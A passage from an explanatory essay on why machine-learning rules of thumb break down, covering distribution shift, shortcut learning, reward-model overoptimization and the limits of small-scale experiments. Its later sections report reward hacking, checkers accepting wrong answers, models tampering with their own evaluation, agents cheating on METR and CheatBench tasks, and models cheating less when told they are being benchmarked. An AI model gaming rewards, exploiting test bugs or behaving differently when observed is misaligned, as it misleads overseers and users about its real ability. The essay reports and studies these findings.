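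If improving ordinary accuracy also improves accuracy elsewhere, special methods for handling shift may add little. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best method. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers the less reassuring explanation that in many of the benchmarks, no shortcut changes in a way that hurts accuracy. In the worked example, these benchmarks would correspond to a shortcut that is still right 90% of the time in use. A line relating the two accuracies on such a benchmark is poor evidence about a hospital where the shortcut fails completely.

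### Where the line disappears or reverses

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. They found no clear line on Camelyon17. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relation, lowering R² (the share of variation that a line explains) to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, as their model of the clouds predicts.

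Teney and colleagues found that the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can reverse. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied little, so they also trained last layers with an extra loss term that pushed them to rely on different features. This widened the range and made the reversal obvious. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as accuracy at the familiar ones increased. They saw reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

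Earlier studies missed these reversals partly because of how researchers select models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends merged into a vertical band. Some studies go further and keep only the models with the best test accuracy before measuring performance on new data, which removes the models that could have shown the rule to be wrong. Teney and colleagues don't claim that reversals are common, and say that their frequency is hard to estimate.

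An average over the new data can hide a reversal as well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Across the models, accuracy on familiar data correlated with accuracy on new data at 0.86. They searched the 71,433 new images for a subset on which better models did worse, and found one of 55,000 images with a correlation of −0.60. For the overall average to rise, accuracy on the other 23% of images must rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the subset. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest region or certain conditions of the lung lining.

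Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subset on models they had not used to select it, which guards against a reversal found by luck in a search through so many images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The reversed subset made up about half of a collection of online comments that models had to label as toxic or not, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

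Mislabelled training data can make a reversal more likely. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 image networks on satellite pictures in which the region could serve as a shortcut for predicting the label. With correct labels, accuracy on familiar and new data rose together. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every label, the relation reversed. Stopping earlier or regularizing more strongly kept the relation positive, though weaker.

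To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 such details, each with a typical size of 1. On familiar data their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3. If a shift in the data moves every detail by 1 in the harmful direction, it adds 10 to the total, which can outweigh the real evidence. Double descent showed that a large network can fit mislabelled examples and still do well on a test from the same source. Sanyal and colleagues' results suggest that the damage may appear only when the source changes. More data can make the damage worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of mislabelling contains more wrong labels to fit.

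Measuring accuracy separately for each group of cases can expose a shortcut that the average hides. In the Waterbirds picture set, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that a standard model had only 57.3% accuracy on its worst group. Kumar slightly altered the training pictures and checked which predictions changed. Predictions changed far more often for pictures that contradict the shortcut, because the model had fitted those pictures one by one. Giving them more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for a method that used the true groups.

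Groups that contradict a shortcut are usually too small to be much help in choosing a model. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had only two examples. Validation scores were much too high, even though they averaged accuracy over the groups, and they sometimes led to the choice of the wrong hyperparameters. A model that guesses between two labels gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search through 20 such models would almost certainly find one with a perfect score on both. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels also fail on groups with strong shortcuts, according to *ODP-Bench* (2025).

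### Larger pretraining and agents

Pretraining on broad data might help by showing a model the new conditions in advance, but it does not guarantee accuracy in deployment. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen describes a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets provides that guarantee. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both familiar and new data. On satellite images, they followed the same line relating test accuracy to accuracy on new data as other models, so at equal test accuracy they were no more robust. On animal photographs from new camera sites, they followed a different line, perhaps because ImageNet contains more varied camera angles. On Camelyon17, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital easier to predict.

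The content of the extra data seems to matter more than the amount. Teney and colleagues cite a study that attributed the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to the distribution of its training data rather than its quantity. If a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of a source's examples, it will still agree in 95% after collecting ten times as many examples from that source. The toxic-comment models with the reversed subset included BERT and GPT-2, so pretraining on general text had not removed the problem there, although both models are small by current standards.

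*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested a more direct remedy on two models that process images and text, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). Fine-tuning on examples of many different shortcuts improved their accuracy on kinds of shortcut absent from that training. As the share of such examples grew, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, which suggests that shortcuts had been helping the models on those pictures. A team choosing between the versions by ordinary test accuracy would reject the more robust one.

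Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites evidence that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in a wide range of settings. Plaut is mainly concerned with agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun, an agent had to get past walls, gaps and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

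The agent could still jump and avoid enemies after the shift, but it had learned to head for the wall, which in training earned the same reward as heading for the coin. This is another case of underspecification, but instead of just giving a wrong answer, as a classifier would, an agent can competently carry out a long plan towards the wrong goal. A larger test on the original levels would have confirmed the 95% figure without revealing the problem.

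Plaut argues that an agent should notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help, because it can't tell from the training data which goal the designers meant. In CoinRun, simple rules worked best, such as asking whenever the agent gave no action a high probability. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random, possibly because a small yellow coin in a new place barely changes the picture. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also did well. This rule makes a request more likely the longer a level takes, and it works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so late help is still useful.

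## Optimizing a proxy reward

The shifts in X-rays and game levels came from outside the model, but developers can also cause a shift themselves by training a model to produce outputs that get a high score. They have no formula for a helpful answer, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. The rule of thumb is that if a learned score agrees with human judgment on sampled outputs, raising the score will improve the outputs. This works up to a point, after which the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse. Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is a general statement of this problem.

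### Reward models and KL divergence

The score usually comes from a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single number, r. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model so that the response they prefer gets the higher number. In the standard form, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

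$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

so a lead of 1 point means that 73% of comparisons should favour y, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

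KL divergence measures how far either method has moved from the starting model. If the starting model gives response y a probability of π₀(y) and the new one gives it π(y), then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is zero when the two are identical, and large when the new model often gives responses that the old one almost never gave. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

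### The gold-model experiment

Measuring where the rule fails takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimized a language model's responses for the proxy's score, and tracked the gold score.

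The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then held in a new experiment with up to 60,000. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, it gives:

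| Samples n | Distance d | Gold score gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 samples would be only 5% below the peak and could easily mistake the difference for noise. By 22,000 samples, a quarter of the gain has been lost.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL for the same change in score, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization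 than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in performance is better established than the exact formula.

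Both studies used a model in place of human labellers, who can prefer answers that only appear to be right. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't capture this further gap between labels and what people want.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing the highest proxy score then selects for both gold score and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each additional point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The gain is smaller than the proxy's, but it never becomes a loss. A constant error does even less harm because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

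Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs outside the range where the proxy was checked. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the responses that people compared. The reward model would learn to use length as a shortcut for quality, and its scores would agree with people's judgments of those responses. Optimization would then produce answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the reward model would keep rewarding extra length even where it no longer helped.

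One response is to collect new comparisons on the changed outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the constants stay the same in each round, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing returns from retraining.

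A more accurate reward model may not help either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. But the survey cites later work in which reward models that reason before scoring consistently beat models that answer directly on validation tasks, but often did worse once developers optimized against them.

### How far the preference data can support optimization

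Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ, and prove that

$$\text{gain in gold score} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that could answer a particular prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so at best they allow someone to pick the best of the 2pM relevant ones, and a budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K.

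The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by about 6 nats and, with p = 1, raises the upper bound on the gain by 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The returns clearly diminish, but √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well. The bound also explains only why gains stop, not why too large a KL budget made results worse in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

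### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty during training, so that the model maximizes

$$\text{average proxy reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

with a larger β keeping it closer to its start. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. The gold score depended on the KL the model had reached, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings.

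Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, or

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, exceeding x with probability 1/x³. Raising the share of responses with errors above 100 from one in a million to 1% adds about 1.5 to the average reward and increases KL by 0.08 nats. Raising the share with errors above 10,000 to just 0.01% adds the same 1.5 but increases KL by only 0.002 nats. If the error instead exceeds x with probability e^(−x), reaching either of these shares adds about 1 to the average reward and increases KL by about 1 nat. With heavy tails, a model can therefore gain reward with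 almost no increase in KL by giving a few responses with enormous errors and leaving the rest unchanged.

| Error X | What the KL penalty achieves |
|---|---|
| heavy-tailed, with a light-tailed true value | some models get unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL and are no better than the start |
| light-tailed and independent of the true value | the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if it has no upper bound |
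| light-tailed but dependent on the true value | no guarantee |

The case in the last row can produce a decline even if the proxy is right on average. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal. The error is zero for responses whose true value is more than one unit from the average, and otherwise normal with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but those above 3 average only 0.34. Few responses are good enough to deserve a score above 3, so most that get one are ordinary responses with a large error.

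Kwa and colleagues think that this kind of dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues saw, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They sampled tens of thousands of token sequences and also searched for sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also concede that training might not find the harmful models whose existence they proved.

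Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but can create a different one. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a rare, ruinous loss.

Another option is to change the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the rule's premise that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the starting model. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than at the start. It replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 for the first change and 10,000 for the second, so the penalty increases as the exploited errors become rarer, whereas the KL penalty decreases.

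The method applies the penalty to how often the model visits each situation and takes each action, and it guarantees that true reward improves when the penalized objective does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is still 44% as strong as at zero correlation.

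### Reasoning models and programmed checkers

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with the recent progress of reasoning models. The checker is still a proxy, because code can pass the tests and fail on other inputs, and a correct answer can follow from invalid reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer encourages guessing, because a guess that passes gets the same reward as a derivation and giving up gets none.

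*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of what happens when a checker accepts wrong answers. In one, training is robust to these errors and any reward hacking comes from the model's earlier training, while in the other, reinforcement learning amplifies the hacking. The kind of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers. But if the checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, and may be easier to produce.

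*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* supports the second account for systematic errors. It trained 4-billion-parameter models with seven deliberately flawed checkers, on a task where a program can compute the true reward of every output exactly. Compared with training on the exact reward, training with one overly lenient checker lowered the true reward in every replication, and the difference was significant in most. Another lenient checker lowered it further. These results come from one task and one training recipe.

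Optimizing a proxy reward can make a model less accurate early in training. When *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers were also longer than the original's, with more citations and legal jargon.

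The KL in that run was still below 0.01 at step 45, but this doesn't necessarily make a KL limit useless, because training software often reports KL per token. If it did so here, the KL over a 300-token answer was about 2 nats, and best-of-n had also changed the gold score substantially at that distance.

A second source of reward can counteract hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could also earn reward by tampering with its own evaluation. The paper supplemented the checker's reward with a second reward from a network trained to tell demonstrations from the model's outputs. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward and hacked very little, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacking. The paper cautions that this won't always work.

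### Scoring models that cheat

Reward hacking also makes finished models hard to measure. In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids as cheating, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

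| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The lowest of the three figures is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model passed the test, which is only a proxy for its ability to do the task. Counting it as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term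 trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Cheating remained common in later tests, but the measured rates varied. *CheatBench* (2026) covers ten kinds of task, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates on it of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a third benchmark, still in progress, on which Opus 5.5 had a rate of about 30%.

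Developers are trying to reduce this behaviour through training. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It attributes the drop to changes, including to how it grades responses during reinforcement learning. But a measured cheating rate is itself a proxy. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers planted.

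In one of peralice's test environments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same mention lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are very tentative, according to peralice. METR raises the same concern about future models, saying that seeing much less misbehaviour could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

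## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they slow progress

Evidence supported each of the seven rules, but each failed under conditions the evidence didn't cover. The cases differ in what changed, who changed it and how much warning there was.

| Rule of thumb | What changed | Who changed it | Could anyone see the failure beforehand? | What repaired the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep models small and regularize | Amount of fresh data per parameter | Researchers, by moving to web text and later repeating it | Yes, from the gap between training and test loss | Tuning the regularization for each model size and corpus |
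| Carry learning rates and batch sizes to larger runs | Batch size, width, length of training | Researchers, by scaling up | Partly: the noise scale gives a rough limit for batches, but small runs gave no sign of trouble with width | Formulas that adjust the learning rate and weight decay together |
| Put most extra compute into model size | Relative weight of warmup, output layer and poor tuning | Researchers, by scaling up | Hardly, because the loss curve looked right | Counting every parameter and tuning each size |
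| Scale up the winner of small experiments | Compute, batch size, quality of tuning | Researchers, by scaling up | Partly: fitted curves can predict a crossover, but not where it falls | Tuning every method separately at several sizes |
| Expect lower loss or longer reasoning to help every task | Model size, training data, length of reasoning | Developers and users | For some tasks, with a smoother metric | Comparing models trained on the same text, and testing the task itself |
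| Trust accuracy on held-out data | Source of the inputs | Other hospitals, new equipment, time | Not from the original data alone | Labelled data from more sources |
| Raise a learned score | The model's own outputs | Training | Not from the score being raised | Stopping early, new comparisons, a different penalty |

Researchers made the changes that broke the first four rules, whereas the X-ray models failed because of changes outside their developers' control. With a learned reward, the developer chooses how hard to optimize, but training determines how the outputs shift.

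### Four mechanisms

A rule can fail because the constraint it addresses no longer limits performance. Regularization helped image classifiers that overfitted, did little for language models that saw each text once, and became valuable again when text had to be repeated. The linear learning-rate rule is another example, because gradient noise is the main limit on the step size only while the batch is below the noise scale. These failures are the easiest to anticipate, because a researcher can measure which constraint applies before changing anything.

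Other rules fail because a factor held fixed in every test begins to matter. Metz used one learning rate at every width, and muP's standard advice on weight decay assumed a fixed number of training steps. Such failures are hard to detect in small runs. On Xiao's narrower models, the learning-rate rule that later proved better showed no advantage.

Two methods' loss curves can also cross, but often for one of the reasons just described. Strong weight decay overtakes the usual setting on repeated text because overfitting has become the main constraint. The learning rate of 2/D overtakes the constant one because width has begun to matter. Crossing is a separate mechanism only if both methods are well tuned and their losses still fall at different rates. Models that gain layers during training may be an example. Researchers dispute whether Muon's lead shrinks because its loss falls at a different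 rate or because a setting is badly scaled.

The inputs can also change, as they did for the X-ray models. Reward optimization has this effect too, because it changes the language model's outputs, which are the reward model's inputs. Images from a new hospital have no particular tendency to be ones a classifier gets wrong, so the change may be harmless. Optimization, however, moves the outputs towards those the reward model overrates. Past accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of future accuracy for a reward model than for a classifier.

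Two of the cases fit the pattern poorly. When larger models do worse on Memo Trap, which penalizes completing a familiar phrase, the questions stay the same and no constraint has changed. The most similar case is the proxy reward, with loss as the proxy and ability as the goal. But that comparison doesn't cover the second case, because longer reasoning can hurt a trained model without any further training.

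The rule for dividing compute is a poor example of a heuristic that works in one regime and fails in another, because it came partly from a measurement error. Porian and colleagues corrected that error without needing larger models than the original study's. The mistake became expensive at larger budgets, but the rule was already wrong at small scale for anyone free to shorten the warmup. The claims that LAMB and several newer optimizers were far better than Adam or AdamW were also doubtful at the scale where researchers first made them.

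### Good ideas dropped and poor ones promoted

A wrong rule slows research when it leads people to misjudge ideas. Xiao describes false negatives, in which researchers drop a good idea because they haven't tuned it well enough, and false positives, in which they adopt a poor one because they compared it with a weak baseline. The same carelessness can cause either error, depending on whether it affects the new method or the baseline.

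An experiment by Gundlach and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The best earlier recipe for LSTMs used dropout, a regularizer that switches off random units during training. With the learning rate tuned for each case, a small LSTM trained on web text reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. By their fitted scaling law, making up that difference through scale would take roughly eight times the compute, which is about as large as the transformer's whole lead at the smallest scale they compared. A comparison that followed the published recipe would therefore have made the LSTM look far worse than it was.

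Both errors used to be easier to correct. Xiao recalls a time when researchers tested an idea on CIFAR-10 and then moved it to ImageNet, where tuning it was still feasible. The inventor of an optimizer could leave the settings to its users. For large language models, even a small question takes a lot of compute to answer. Xiao's example is whether to cap the gradient's length at 1 or 2 in a model with 100 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, each run takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so comparing the two values once takes about four times the compute used to train Gopher. Xiao instead expects teams to test at one scale after another until the curves cross or the teams feel confident enough to stop. Evaluating a single idea this way may take days or weeks, more than 100 processors and a group of researchers.

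Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 would help at full size, but can test only three at that size. In its small experiments, 6 of the 10 good ideas pass, and so do 18 of the other 90. Only a quarter of the ideas that pass are good, so if the team picks three of them at random, there is a 40% chance that none will help. With better tuning, 9 good ideas and 5 others might pass, and the chance that none of the three will help would fall to 3%.

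False negatives are probably the more persistent of the two, because a rejected idea gets no further test that could show the rejection was wrong, while an idea that wins small experiments will eventually get a large run that may expose it. Gundlach and colleagues give a possible example. Researchers long considered plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, but a 2025 study that they cite found only a very small gap with the right hyperparameters. In their own experiments, loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate under SGD as under AdamW. But SGD was less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 sequences, so the field may have lost little by dropping it.

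Xiao adds that testing existing ideas at scale gets too little credit and deserves at least as much recognition as proposing new ones. Researchers who are rewarded only for new ideas with good small-scale results will also tend to search among methods that do well at small scale.

### How much progress depended on scale

If small experiments undervalue some methods, there should be evidence of it in the history of language models. Gundlach and colleagues looked for that evidence in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. A new method has an efficiency gain of 10 if it reaches the same loss as the old one with a tenth of the compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms produced an efficiency gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

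Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where this gain came from by removing or replacing one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The product of the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, was 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

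They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. With an assumed floor of 1.9 subtracted from the loss, the fits were

$$\text{transformer: } 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad\qquad \text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

where C is compute in FLOP. An early-style transformer, without four later improvements, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. So the later improvements were worth about the same at every scale they tested, while the architecture itself was worth more at larger scales.

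Extending the curves to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a gain of 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer. Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' division of compute with that of Hoffmann and colleagues contributes a calculated factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, each contribution is measured by its logarithm. The two changes whose gains depend on compute account for 88% of the total measured this way.

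Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The largest would have taken about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure extrapolates to roughly 65,000 times more compute than the data cover. Xiao's fitted curves failed within a factor of about 30. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, can move the total gain as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned at some sizes, since the team found little earlier work on how to scale it.

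The factor of 3.7 comes from the original constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the same calculation gives about 2.3. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the earlier rule exactly, but GPT-3 and Gopher were smaller than it recommended.

The figure of 22,000 is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that it may be about ten times too high, because the newer models in the data also used more compute. If so, no gap remains for other innovations to explain. Still, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every version of the calculation.

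This evidence on stalling is mixed. Most of the innovations had nearly the same value at every scale tested, so a small experiment would have ranked them correctly. The transformer was ahead even in the smallest comparison. If the fitted curves held at smaller scales, they would cross at about 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute where the fits begin. Small experiments would therefore have picked the right architecture and only understated its lead. But an architecture that overtook its rival only at 10^21 FLOP would look worse in every test that most academic groups can afford. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, but they can't estimate from their data how often it happens, because they studied only innovations that the field had kept.

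### Built-in knowledge and suitable hardware

Poor comparisons are one explanation for slow progress. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) blames another, the habit of building human knowledge into AI systems. Researchers plan as if the available compute will stay the same, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Adding it helps at first, but the gains plateau and it "even inhibits further progress". Meanwhile compute becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, end up performing better.

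Sutton's examples come from several decades of research. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that used much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

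In this case, the constraint that changed was compute. Better tuning would not have prevented this kind of delay, because the hand-built systems were better with the compute available at the time. In 2019, Sutton listed convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that computer vision still used. A year later, the vision transformer removed most of that built-in structure and did better than convolutional networks when trained on enough images, which supports Sutton's argument beyond the cases he chose.

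But his lesson is also a rule of thumb, and it depends on compute being the constraint that loosens. When images are scarce, convolutional networks still tend to perform better. If compute keeps growing much faster than the supply of new text, built-in knowledge could become useful again for language models. The lesson also doesn't help much in deciding how to divide compute between model size and data, since both sides in that disagreement relied on scale.

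Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts more weight on hardware and software. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available tools rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients, by 1963 and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and pass data through a narrow channel to memory, so they are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need.

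The solution came from graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Software had also suited other approaches better. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

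Hooker sees the same problem in newer ideas. Capsule networks were meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as difficulty with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very slowly on GPUs and other chips built for matrix multiplication. Designing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers build for methods that customers already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers. If chips increasingly suit them, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces text by gradually refining a noisy draft.

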